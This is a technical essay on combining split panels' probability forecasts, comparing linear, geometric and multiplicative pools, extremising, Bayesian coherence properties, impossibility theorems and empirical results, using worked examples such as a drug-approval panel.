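Every linear pool gives 9% for both sectors together, whatever the weights, because Laura and Ray both report 9%. But they have opposite reasons. Laura expects real estate to suffer, Ray expects the labour market to suffer, and each is the specialist in the sector the other is pessimistic about. If they deferred to each other on their specialities, both would say 90% for each sector and, treating the sectors as unrelated, 81% for the two together. Someone who asked the committee only about the combined event would see perfect agreement, even if she read every individual report.

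Economists call this *spurious unanimity*. The objection to respecting it was first made about preferences. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle doesn't distinguish between people who agree for the same reasons and those who agree for different ones. Two litigants may both prefer a trial to a settlement because each is sure of winning. At least one of them is mistaken, so their shared preference is poor evidence that a trial is a good idea. Applied to beliefs, the objection is that the agreement on 9% is a coincidence produced by two disagreements, so the committee has no reason to treat the figure as established.

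There is still a case for the 9%. Suppose the bank will raise rates only if the chance of limited harm to both sectors is at least 30%. Laura and Ray would both vote against raising them. A rule that returned 40% would make the committee raise rates even though every member opposes doing so and rejects the probability behind the decision. It would be hard to call that result the committee's opinion.

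The 9% may also be correct. If one member understands the whole economy and the other doesn't, the chance is 9% whichever of them it is. If each is right about their own sector, it is 81%, assuming the sectors are unrelated. If a separate coin toss decided who was right about each sector, it would be 25%. The dispute is therefore about whether a member who is right about one sector is also right about the other. The linear pool, read as a random draw of one member, assumes so. In Hill's story the members are specialists, so that assumption looks wrong, but it might be quite reasonable for two general-purpose economic models.

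Evans and Guo defend the linear pool because it preserves a different kind of agreement, about whether the data favour a hypothesis. On their account, data favour a hypothesis if they raise its probability, which happens when the data are more likely under that hypothesis than the analyst expected overall. If this is true for every analyst, it is also true for the linear pool, because the pool's expectation is the average of theirs. Other rules don't guarantee this. But the analysts must share a statistical model, and Evans and Guo assume that each has already checked their prior against the data. This check rules out combining priors with little overlap, which Evans and Guo welcome. Two confident camps are likely to have such priors.

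Unanimity preservation, as the theorem states it, applies only when members agree about everything, and Laura and Ray don't. Eventwise independence extends it to them, because it makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities members give that event. Two members who agreed about everything and gave the combined event 9% would have to get 9% from the pool, so Laura and Ray must get 9% too. The geometric pool satisfies unanimity preservation and gives Laura and Ray 25%, so one can reject spurious unanimity and still insist that a panel in complete agreement should get its own opinion back.

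Dietrich and List (2013) propose replacing eventwise independence with a rule that pools the basic events first and uses the results to constrain the probabilities of other events. Here, the committee would pool the two sectors separately. With equal weights, each sector would have a 50% chance of limited harm. The chance of limited harm to both could then be anything from 0% to 50%, so the committee would still need a view on how the sectors are connected. Other theorists have restricted the Pareto principle instead. Hill points out that two of these proposals restrict it so much that the group's probabilities need not be connected to its members' probabilities.

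### Pooling confidence as well as probability

Hill wants to respect consensus but also take into account how firmly people hold the judgements they seem to share. Hill models a person's beliefs as nested sets of probability distributions. The smallest set contains only her best guess, and larger sets add distributions further from it. She holds a judgement with high confidence if it is true of every distribution in a large set. Laura might be very confident that the labour market's figure is above 70% but much less confident that real estate's is below 30%.

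People with different best guesses can reach a consensus if each sets aside the judgements they are least confident in, moving to a large enough set of distributions. In the version used here, the pooled opinion is the distribution they can reach with the smallest average concession. If the sets are spheres around each best guess and distance is measured by squared difference, the result is the linear pool. For Hill, this shows what is wrong with averaging, which treats Laura as equally confident about labour and real estate.

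The remedy is to let the sets be narrower in some directions than in others. The committee chooses the coherent distribution p that minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (p(j) − pᵢ(j))²

where i runs over the members, j runs over the issues (labour, real estate and both), and wᵢⱼ is the confidence in member i's opinion on issue j. A weight can now depend on the topic. Since the search covers only coherent distributions, the results always add up, which the proposals of the 1980s could not ensure.

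Suppose each specialist has a weight of 0.75 on their own sector and 0.25 on the other, and the combined event has hardly any weight. The pooled probability of limited harm is then 70% for each sector. Combining these figures with the agreed 9% for both sectors would be incoherent, because the chance of limited harm to at least one sector would be 70% + 70% − 9%, or 131%. Hill's rule gives 40% for both, the lowest coherent figure.

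| Rule | Labour market | Real estate | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| Hill, hardly any weight on "both" | 70% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Hill, overwhelming weight on "both" | 54.5% | 54.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Hill, with a belief that the sectors are unrelated | 70% | 70% | 49% | 9% |

As the last column shows, a 70% chance of limited harm in each sector and a 40% chance of limited harm in both leave no probability that both sectors suffer more than limited harm. Laura and Ray each gave that case 9%, so it would be dangerous for a central bank to rely on a pool that rules it out. The final row avoids this problem because Hill also lets members express some degree of confidence that the two sectors are unrelated, instead of giving a separate opinion about the combined event. The pool then multiplies 70% by 70%. With equal weights on the sectors,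 this version gives 25%.

The second and third rows differ only in how much weight the combined event has, and the figure that decides the policy goes from 40% to 9%. Someone has to set that weight and decide which events count as issues, so Hill's rule gives an agenda-setter the influence that eventwise independence rules out. The rule also requires a common scale for different people's confidence. Hill acknowledges this and suggests ways to calibrate confidence between people. These requirements demand a lot of a panel of strangers, but are perhaps reasonable for a standing committee whose members know one another's strengths.

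Hill's rule would not improve on the weighted average for the drug panel's original question, because the two are the same when there is a single yes-or-no issue and differences are squared. The rule could help if approval depended on separate issues, such as whether the drug works and whether the regulator will finish its review in time, and each camp knew more than the other about one of them.

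## Averaging or adding the log odds

For a single yes-or-no question, the main alternatives to averaging the probabilities all start by adding up log odds. If ℓᵢ is the log odds of member i's probability and L is the log odds of the pooled probability, then

L = k × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)

and the rules differ only in the factor k. It is 1/n for the geometric pool and 1 for the multiplicative pool. Extremising the geometric pool by a number d gives a factor of d/n, which is usually somewhere in between. For the drug panel, raising k from 0.1 to 1 takes the probability of approval from 30% down to 0.02%. Choosing a rule from this family means deciding how much of each report to count as evidence that the other reports don't already contain.

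### New evidence that everyone sees

Suppose the drug company now publishes a trial result, and all ten forecasters agree that the result is four times as likely if the drug will be approved as if it won't. The organiser could update the pooled probability by multiplying its odds by four. Or she could ask the forecasters to update their own probabilities and then pool those. A rule is *externally Bayesian* if the two procedures always give the same answer.

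| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 77% | 52% |
| Geometric pool | 63% | 63% |
| Geometric pool, extremised by 2.5 | 32% | 79% |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.08% | 99.5% |

The geometric pool passes because the trial adds log 4 to every member's log odds, and therefore to their average. If the members update before pooling, the extremised pool adds 2.5 times that amount. The multiplicative pool adds ten times that amount, as if each member had read about a different trial.

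The linear pool fails because its weights stay fixed. The low camp goes from 2% to 7.5% and the high camp from 90% to 97%, which average 52%. Suppose such a result had an 80% chance of appearing before an approval and a 20% chance otherwise. The high camp would have given this result a 74% probability beforehand and the low camp 21%, so updating the weights as Evans and Guo describe raises the high camp's weight from 50% to 78%. The weighted average is then 77%, the same as when the organiser pools before updating.

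Dietrich and List defend external Bayesianity by arguing that, without it, people can manipulate the pool by choosing when to disclose information. For example, a company that wanted a high published figure from a linear pool with fixed weights would release its good news after the forecasters had reported.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the geometric pool, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, is the only externally Bayesian rule. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the rules that have this property. As Dietrich and List explain, they include versions of the geometric pool in which the weights depend on the members' opinions, provided that shared evidence never changes the weights. The median of an odd number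 of forecasts on a yes-or-no question is one of these, since shared evidence moves everybody's log odds equally and leaves the same person in the middle. Dietrich and List regard the extra conditions that single out the ordinary geometric pool as technical and not very compelling.

### Evidence that only one member has

Now suppose only one forecaster in the low camp learns the trial result. If she tells the others, the geometric pool gives 63%. If she keeps it to herself and reports 7.5% instead of 2%, the pool gives 33%. Her evidence then shifts the pooled log odds only a tenth as much, because the pool averages her report with nine others.

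The multiplicative pool gives 0.08% whether she updates alone or the organiser pools first and then updates. Dietrich and List call this property *individualwise Bayesianity* and prove that only multiplicative pools have it. Their proof starts with a panel whose members all consider every outcome equally likely. From there, a member could reach any opinion by updating on suitable private evidence, so the property requires her report to multiply the pool by exactly her probabilities. Repeating this for each member gives the product of all their probabilities, times the pooled probabilities the rule assigned to the original panel.

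The simple version of the multiplicative pool assumes that everyone started at 50%. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derived the general formula for people who have a common prior and whose private evidence is independent given the outcome. In log odds, for a yes-or-no question, it is

L = b + (ℓ₁ − b) + … + (ℓₙ − b)

where b is the log odds of the common prior. Each bracket measures how far a member's private evidence moved her.

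Multiplying the sum of the brackets by k extremises from a starting point in the same way. For the drug panel, the result then depends heavily on the starting point.

| Starting probability | Geometric pool | Extremised by 2.5 | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 76% | 99.999% |
| 20% | 30% | 49% | 98% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 30% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 30% | 11% | 0.02% |

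Every row uses the same ten reports. If the forecasters started below 30%, the high camp's evidence outweighs the low camp's, and adding it up pushes the pool towards 100%. If they started above 30%, adding it up pushes the pool towards 0%. Extremising a split panel therefore favours one camp, and an analyst who always extremises from 50% picks that camp without looking at the evidence.

An organiser can learn something about the starting point by asking members for their probabilities before and after they saw their private evidence. Dietrich shows that the organiser needs only these probabilities, not the evidence itself. The same method works when members started from different places, if the group accepts each member's reading of her own evidence. Suppose the low camp's members began at 5% and fell to 2%, while the high camp's members began at 80% and rose to 90%. Each low forecaster's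 evidence divides the odds by about 2.6, and each high forecaster's multiplies them by 2.25. Together, the ten members' evidence only halves the odds, so a group that started at 50% would end at 34%. These camps disagree mainly because of their priors, and the simple multiplicative pool gives 0.02% because it treats those priors as evidence.

### An argument from the order of reading

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) support the simple multiplicative rule without mentioning private evidence. A reader gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election, then reads a column by someone equally competent and well informed who says 80%. Averaging the two probabilities would take her to 60%, but the multiplicative rule takes her to 73%, because multiplying odds of 2 to 3 by odds of 4 to 1 gives 8 to 3.

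Her new opinion about this candidate should also change her opinions about others. She can make those changes by Jeffrey conditionalisation, which uses the new chance of a win but leaves her probabilities conditional on a win, and on a loss, unchanged. She then reads a second column, about a candidate for a different seat, and repeats the process. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that the order in which she reads the columns shouldn't affect her final opinions.

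In the worked example, a reader starts with a 30% chance that both candidates will win, 10% for the first alone, 20% for the second alone and 40% for neither. She then reads two columnists, one who gives the first candidate 80% and another who gives the second candidate 60%. Under the multiplicative rule, she ends up giving the second candidate 72%, whichever column she reads first. If she instead averages her probability with each columnist's in turn, she ends up at 59% or 63%, depending on the order.

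Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the multiplicative rule is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant and meets four other conditions. The rule must treat the two opinions symmetrically, respond continuously to changes in them, leave two opinions of 50% at 50%, and give a higher result when one opinion is 50% and the other rises. They don't think these requirements suit every case. For instance, symmetry is wrong if one person knows more, and sometimes the order does matter.

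The argument is also limited for a panel with camps, because the pooling rule uses only the two probabilities and can't account for where they came from. If both columnists had relied on the same poll, the order of reading them still wouldn't matter, but the reader would count the poll twice. The fact that order doesn't matter is therefore a good reason to multiply odds only after someone has checked for common sources.

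### When separate evidence should not simply add up

Adding log odds isn't always justified, even when the sources are separate. Suppose two people watch different series of 98 tosses of the same bent coin, having started with every bias equally likely. One sees a single head and the other sees 89, so they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2% and 90%. Someone who had seen all 196 tosses would say 46%, the same as the linear pool. Adding their log odds would give 16%. Dietrich's formula requires the two series to be independent given the result of the next toss, but they are independent only given the coin's bias.

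Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Geometric Pooling* that this happens quite generally. When two people have watched equally large samples, averaging their predictions comes close to using all the data. The paper also considers pooling their whole distributions over a coin's possible biases. If one person saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other saw 30, the geometric pool is what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The combined evidence is 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool correctly favors a fair coin but understates how strong the evidence is. The linear pool has two peaks, although the combined data point clearly to a fair coin.

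This is a serious argument for averaging the drug panel's probabilities if each camp has studied a sample of similar drugs. But if those samples gave 2% and 90%, most people would doubt that the camps had studied the same kind of drug.

Combined evidence can also be much stronger than the sum of its parts. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, credits the philosopher Toby Ord with an example. Three players, A, B and C, are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. A and B each look at their own card and say that C has a 50% chance of winning. Their answers show that neither has the king, so C is certain to win. The linear, geometric and simple multiplicative pools all give 50%. Starting from the correct prior of one in three raises the multiplicative pool only to 67%, because the formula doesn't account for the fact that if C lacked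 the king, A or B would have it.

### Partly overlapping evidence

Most panels fall between the extremes of fully shared and fully separate evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the extremes with a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one coin, and two forecasters who each see it land heads once give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled probability is still 2/3, which the geometric pool gives. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, which the multiplicative pool gives. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

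The example extends to larger groups. If five forecasters see one flip and five see another, the evidence amounts to two flips, so the correct pool is the geometric pool extremised by a factor of two, the number of separate pieces of evidence in the panel. Satopää and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which each forecaster sees some share of a pool of information, and show how the best amount of extremising depends on how much those shares overlap. They criticise the usual practice of averaging first and then picking a factor that fits past data, because it explains little and can overfit.

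The overlap may also differ between the camps in a split panel. The table shows the probability that the drug panel's combined evidence would justify under four assumptions about its sources, if everyone started at 50%.

| Sources | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| One shared by the low camp, five separate in the high camp | 99.9% |
| One shared by each camp | 16% |
| Ten separate sources | 0.02% |
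| Five separate in the low camp, one shared by the high camp | About 1 in 31 million |

No positive value of k can produce the top row, because the ten log odds have a negative sum, and multiplying that sum by a positive number keeps the pool below 50%. An organiser who suspects this kind of imbalance has to give the members different weights.

In another 2021 paper, Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that works reasonably well when the overlap is unknown. They assumed an adversary who chooses what the forecasters know to make the pool perform as badly as possible, provided that each extra forecaster adds less than the one before. The best factor in that setting approaches 1.73 as the panel grows. Their theory is about estimates of quantities, and Sevilla applied it to log odds. For the drug panel, a factor of 1.73 gives 19% when measured from 50%, and 26% from a base rate of 36%.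 The guarantee fails for the card players, because what A and B know is more valuable together than separately.

In a comment on Sevilla's post, Neyman strongly suspected that forecasts should be extremised less when they are close together, since similar forecasts suggest overlapping information. This is hard to apply to a split panel, because the distance between the camps suggests separate evidence while the agreement within each camp suggests shared evidence. If both are true, the panel has two pieces of evidence, and the extremising factor should be about two.

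### Zeros and near-zeros

Suppose nine forecasters say 90% and one says 0%. The linear pool is 81%, but every rule that averages or adds log odds gives 0%, because the log odds of zero are negative infinity. If another forecaster said 100%, the log odds pool would be undefined.

A forecaster can get almost the same effect without reporting zero. If one member of the drug panel's low camp lowers her report, the pools change as follows.

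| Her report | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46% | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46% | 20% |
| 1 in a million | 46% | 14% |
| 1 in a billion | 46% | 7% |

Whether this is a defect depends on how she arrived at her number. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) defends the veto for people who share a prior and only ever learn true things. They give a possibility zero probability only when their evidence rules it out, so the group should rule it out too. In this setting, geometrically pooling the members' probabilities for every possible state of the world gives exactly the same result as updating the common prior on all their evidence. Linear pooling generally doesn't. For the engineer and the meteorologist, it gave a doomed launch a 45% chance.

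Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that other rules, such as one based on the harmonic mean, do just as well in this setting. A person who reports her probability for every possible state has also effectively revealed her evidence, since the zeros show what she has ruled out, and the listener could update on that evidence directly. The defence also applies only to zeros that come from true evidence, but a forecaster who says 0% out of carelessness or for effect has the same veto.

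If an AI system or a person rounds 0.4% down to zero, an organiser might set a floor, such as 1%, before pooling. The floor then becomes part of the rule, and on a split panel it can matter as much as the choice of k. If five reports are 90% and the organiser raises five others from zero to the floor, the geometric pool is 23% with a floor of 1% and 9% with a floor of 0.1%.

### How the rules have done on human forecasts

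The best-known evidence for extremising comes from forecasts of world events. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) asked more than 1,300 experts to predict 69 geopolitical events. Their rule, which has one adjustable parameter called the extremising factor, was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. According to the post *Aggregating forecasts*, they estimated that the factor with the best Brier score lay between 1.161 and 3.921. That range leaves the drug panel's answer open, since a factor of 1.161 gives 27% and a factor of 3.921 gives 3%.

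*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) compared correcting forecasts for miscalibration before and after averaging them, using both probabilities and log odds. Among the simpler models, the best one corrected each person's forecasts first and then averaged the log odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than that of a simple average, and it did better on 86% of the questions. Some of that improvement comes from the correction rather than from the use of log odds.

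Sevilla compared the rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The table gives each rule's Brier scores (lower is better) with equal weights and with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Rule | Equal weights | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric pool, best-fitting factor (about 1.5) | 0.126 | 0.111 |
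| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities in both columns, and extremising helped further. The theoretical factor did as well as the one Sevilla fitted to the outcomes, so overfitting is a less likely explanation for the improvement. The last row slightly overstates performance because it uses 36%, the share of these same questions that resolved yes, although Sevilla found that this share had been fairly stable over time. Weighting by recency made more difference than the choice between averages. A linear pool of mostly recent forecasts beat an equally weighted geometric pool.

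These results support extremised log odds as a default for large groups of human forecasters, though linear pooling has sometimes done better for language models. The results are much weaker evidence about split panels, because scores averaged over all questions mostly reflect ordinary disagreement. If one in ten of the 69 geopolitical questions had divided the experts into two camps, that would be about seven questions. Distinguishing an event frequency of 30% from one of 46% by more than two standard errors would take about 40 independent questions, all split like the drug panel.

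### Sevilla and Mennen

Writers on forecasting have long argued over which of the two averages to use. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) recommends the geometric mean of the odds (the geometric pool) as the default. Sevilla's reasons are its accuracy in two large comparisons, its sensible treatment of extreme forecasts, and the claim that it is the only method that makes a group behave like a Bayesian. That last claim is too strong, because the median is a counterexample. Alex Mennen replied to supporters of the geometric pool with *Average probabilities, not log odds*.

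Their main disagreement is about extreme probabilities. People who favour log odds think an expert who says 1 in a million must have strong evidence, which the linear pool discards by treating her almost like an expert who says 1 in 1,000. Mennen answers that an extreme probability needn't reflect strong evidence. Suppose two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence a probability of about 1 in a million, as anyone would for a fair coin. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. Only the second expert claims to know something remarkable, but the geometric pool gives that sequence about 0.03%, while the linear pool gives it 5%. Mennen is right about this case, but it also supports measuring evidence relative to the prior. If the prior is 1 in a million, the first expert has no evidence, and the multiplicative pool would return the second expert's 10%.

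A commenter on Mennen's essay offered a case where the geometric pool does better. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric pool is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter pointed out that the same ten numbers could be estimates of the chance that a person will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people based their estimates on the sequence's length, while the tenth looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. In that case the linear pool's 1% is too low, and the geometric pool is even further off.

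Another reply reported a simulation in which experts looked at the same changing probability at different random times. All of them were calibrated, but those who looked later knew more, and their forecasts tended to be more extreme. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. Mennen at first objected that the simulated experts were overconfident, then accepted that they weren't. The simulated experts differ in how up to date they are, so the simulation fits a split panel only if the camps disagree because one has seen later news.

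Ord asked what the pooled probability would be used for. Suppose someone can have 10 for certain or a chance p of winning 500, and two experts estimate p at 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool is about 5%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so she should take it. She should refuse if she uses the geometric pool, which is about 1% and makes the gamble worth only about 5. Ord thinks the linear pool does better here. If the second expert had said one in a billion, the geometric pool would have made the gamble look nearly worthless, despite the other expert's 10%.

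Suppose the same 10% and 0.1% are estimates of an institution's annual chance of failing, and a decision depends on how long it will last. The linear pool implies an expected life of about 20 years, and the geometric pool about 100. Ord prefers to average the expected lives under the two estimates, 10 years and 1,000 years, which gives 505 years. That corresponds to an annual rate of about 0.2%, the harmonic mean of the two estimates.

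All of these answers can come from one set of beliefs. If each expert has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of failure in the first year is 5%, and the expected life is 505 years. The two figures are compatible because each year the institution survives is evidence for the more optimistic expert. After 20 years, its annual chance of failure has fallen to about 1.2%. Pooling the annual rates into one number and using it for every year is therefore a mistake. A user who needs the expected life, or anything else that isn't proportional to the probability, should calculate it separately for each camp and then pool the results.

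Sevilla already makes an exception for this kind of situation and recommends averaging the probabilities when they come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Sevilla reserves the geometric pool for experts who have taken everything into account, and recommends the median for data with badly calibrated outliers that can't be removed. The exception for mutually exclusive models brings the two sides closer together, since Mennen's clearest case for averaging is one in which exactly one model is roughly correct.

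It also covers many split panels. The drug panel's low camp may be reasoning from the record of similar drugs, and its high camp from a biological mechanism. The organiser can check whether the high camp has allowed for being wrong by asking how likely approval would be if the mechanism turned out not to matter. If they say 2%, and explain that their 90% took the mechanism for granted, then the high camp's forecast applies if the mechanism matters and the low camp's applies if it doesn't. The organiser should average the two, weighting the high forecast by the probability that the mechanism matters and the low forecast by the probability that it doesn't. At even odds, that gives 46%, and if the mechanism has only a one in four chance of mattering, it gives 24%.

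## What no pooling rule can do

Every rule so far lacks some property that a user might reasonably want. For several combinations of properties, there are proofs that no rule can have them all. The conflicts between these properties are often small when forecasters roughly agree and large when they split into camps.

### Trusting each forecaster, then averaging them

Suppose someone who wants to know whether it will rain can consult two forecasters, Al and Bert. She plans to adopt Al's forecast if she hears only his, and Bert's if she hears only his. If she hears both, she plans to take a weighted average, using the same weights whatever the forecasts are. She also thinks the two might disagree. No one with coherent probabilities can meet all of these conditions. Bradley proved this in 2017, and Gallow proved it independently a year later in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*.

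The proof is short. Let A and B be the two forecasts, and let α and β be the weights, both positive and adding up to 1. If she hears only that Al says a, her probability of rain must be the average of what she would believe after each forecast that Bert might have given. That is

a = αa + β × E[B | A = a]

where E[B | A = a] is the value she expects for Bert's forecast, given Al's. Because α = 1 − β, the equation simplifies to E[B | A = a] = a. By the same reasoning, E[A | B = b] = b, so each forecast is the expected value of the other. It follows that the expected value of A × B equals that of A², and also that of B². Therefore

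E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

A square is never negative, so its expected value can be zero only if she is certain that Al and Bert will agree.

Schwarz gives an informal reason in *How to serve two epistemic masters*. If Al's forecast is unusually low, say 1%, Bert's is more likely to be higher than lower. Someone who hears both forecasts would usually end up above 1%, so she can't consistently believe 1% on hearing Al's alone.

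The effect is easy to calculate for forecasts like the drug panel's. Suppose a user gives equal weight to two forecasters who always say either 2% or 90%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the second will contradict the first, her estimate after a first report of 2% should be 24%, halfway between 2% and 46%. After a first report of 90%, it should be 68%. Even a 10% chance of contradiction raises her estimate after a first report of 2% to 6.4%. Someone who takes a single forecaster's answer at face value therefore can't consistently plan to average it with the answer of a second forecaster who might disagree.

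Gallow would give up the plan to adopt each forecast on its own. The user could discount both forecasters, as in this calculation, or defer only to the one she ranks higher. He argues that letting the weights vary with the forecasts doesn't solve the problem in general. In his worked example, each forecaster says either 1/3 or 2/3, and the contradiction requires only the weaker assumption that she will believe any figure they agree on. He finds that assumption hard to deny.

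If the forecasters have separate evidence, it is easy to deny that a forecast they share should be adopted unchanged. When the two forecasters with independent clues both said 80%, the event happened 94% of the time. Schwarz instead gives up averaging as a general policy and combines conflicting forecasts case by case. This seems the better choice for forecasters with good records. Adopting either forecast when it is the only one available amounts to treating both forecasters as calibrated, and Ranjan and Gneiting already showed that an average of differing calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated.

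Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, extended the theorem to other averages. Their result covers every rule that returns the shared forecast when the two forecasters agree and a figure strictly between their forecasts when they disagree. It assumes that each forecaster has a finite list of possible forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, these rules include the geometric pool. *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement* covers any finite number of experts.

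With finite lists, Schwarz's reasoning about low forecasts explains why. Suppose 2% is the lowest forecast any expert ever gives. When one expert says 2%, the pooled figure is 2% if the others say the same, and higher if they don't. So a user who has heard just that expert can believe 2% only if she is certain that the others would say 2% too. The same argument then applies to the next-lowest forecast, and so on up the list.

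Wroński and Gyenis also found that, oddly, a rule of this kind can force someone to discount the more informative of two sources only because of what the other might say. In their example, a parent wants to know whether a child's cookie had a peanut butter and jelly filling. One teacher, Dan, remembers only the cookie's colour and will say either 40% or 60%. Another, Eve, remembers only its shape, which is a more informative clue, and will say either 30% or 70%. If the parent combines their answers with such a rule, she can't take Eve's answer at face value, because after Eve says 30% every possible combined figure is above 30%. She can still trust Dan's.

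The paper considers two ways around this problem. The first is to accept approximate trust, which sacrifices little if the forecasters seldom differ by much. The second is the simple multiplicative pool, which can go outside the range of the reports and allows the parent to trust both teachers. When Dan says 40%, for example, the combined figure is 22% if Eve says 30% and 61% if she says 70%. These average to 40% if Eve says 30% slightly more often than 70%.

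This escape fails for other pairs. If one forecaster says 70% or 80% and the other says 60% or 90%, the multiplicative pool goes above 80% whenever the first says 80%. This happens because the pool assumes that everyone started at 50%. If it rains on 75% of days, and the forecasters' evidence is independent given the weather, a pool that starts from 75% gives 67% or 92% when the first forecaster says 80%. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average to exactly 80%.

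A panel can also avoid this limit by reporting more than one number, as in Baccelli and Stewart's defence of geometric pooling. If the engineer and the meteorologist had each reported a probability for every possible fault, and not just for a launch, the geometric pool would have given the correct 100% whenever both put the chance of a launch at 90%.

A middle figure can still be right for a particular split, as 50% was exactly right when the two independent clues conflicted. But if both camps are calibrated, a rule that gives the middle figure whenever they split and the agreed figure whenever they agree can't be right in every case.

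### The form and the timetable

With three or more possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Genest proved in 1984 that a rule with both eventwise independence and external Bayesianity ignores all opinions but one. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, state the result as four requirements that no rule can meet together: eventwise independence, external Bayesianity, unanimity preservation, and the absence of a dictator.

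To see why they conflict, take a linear pool of two members with weights λ and 1 − λ, and let P(E) and Q(E) be the probabilities they gave to some evidence E before anyone learned it. If the organiser pools first and then updates on E, the result is an average of the members' updated opinions, but the first member's weight is now

λ′ = λP(E) / (λP(E) + (1 − λ)Q(E))

If the members update first, the weight is still λ. Madansky proved in 1964 that the two procedures agree only if the members gave E the same probability, if they agree about the event in question after learning E, or if one of them has all the weight. Two camps that disagree about most things will rarely meet either of the first two conditions.

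Elkin and Pettigrew would rather give up external Bayesianity. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert racegoers. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in a newspaper that she won. Daniel now has the better record, so he should have more influence over the forecast for today's race. If Daniel had given Sugar's win a probability of 90% and Fang had given it 10%, the formula would raise Daniel's weight from 50% to 90%.

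Dietrich takes the opposite view in *A theory of Bayesian groups*. If a group is to count as a rational agent, it must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule when it learns something. Averaging fails this requirement, which Dietrich calls "a death penalty for the averaging rule". A bookmaker can offer a group that violates the requirement a series of bets that is certain to lose it money. Dietrich adds that the requirement should hold however many members have learned something. But a group that updates this way on every member's private information must also adopt every member's certainties. That is reasonable if members are certain only of what they have established, but dangerous on a panel with two confident camps.

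A linear pool with updated weights follows Bayes' rule, as it did for the drug panel. But nobody can calculate Daniel's new weight without a record of what he and Fang said before they opened the newspaper. The conflict between the two sides therefore applies to rules that use only the current reports, and an organiser who keeps the old ones can largely avoid it.

An organiser without such records has to choose which weakness to accept. The linear pool's result depends on whether news arrives before or after the members report, and the geometric pool's result depends on how the form divides the outcomes. Both effects are small when the members' forecasts are close. If two members say 40% and 60%, and news then multiplies everyone's odds by four, the linear pool is 80% if the organiser pools before applying the news and 79% if she pools afterwards. For the drug panel, the corresponding figures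 were 77% and 52%.

Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both give a dry day 50%. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Under the geometric pool, listing heavy and light rain separately raised the chance of a dry day from 50% to about 51%. Listing "undecided" separately raised the drug's chance of approval from 30% to 51%.

### Events that everyone considers unrelated

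Forecasters who disagree about how likely two events are may still agree that the events are unrelated, so that learning about one wouldn't change the probability of the other. Averaging their forecasts generally destroys that agreement, though it seems natural for a pool to preserve it. In Pennock and Wellman's example, one forecaster gives each of two events 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. Both consider the events unrelated, so the first gives a 25% chance that both happen, and the second gives 48%. The linear pool averages these forecasts, giving the events 65% and 55%, and a 36.5% chance that both happen. If the pool treated the events as unrelated, that chance would be 35.75%.

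The discrepancy is tiny here, but it grows with the distance between the members. For two members with weights λ and 1 − λ, it is

λ(1 − λ)(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are their probabilities for one event, and y₁ and y₂ are their probabilities for the other. It disappears only if one member has all the weight or if the two agree about at least one of the events.

Suppose the drug panel also considers a second drug, from a different company. The low camp gives each drug 2% and the high camp gives each 90%. All ten members consider the two decisions unrelated.

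| | First drug approved | Second drug approved | Both approved | Second, once the first is approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low camp | 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 2% |
| High camp | 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 46% | 46% | 41% | 88% |
| Geometric pool | 30% | 30% | 9% | 30% |

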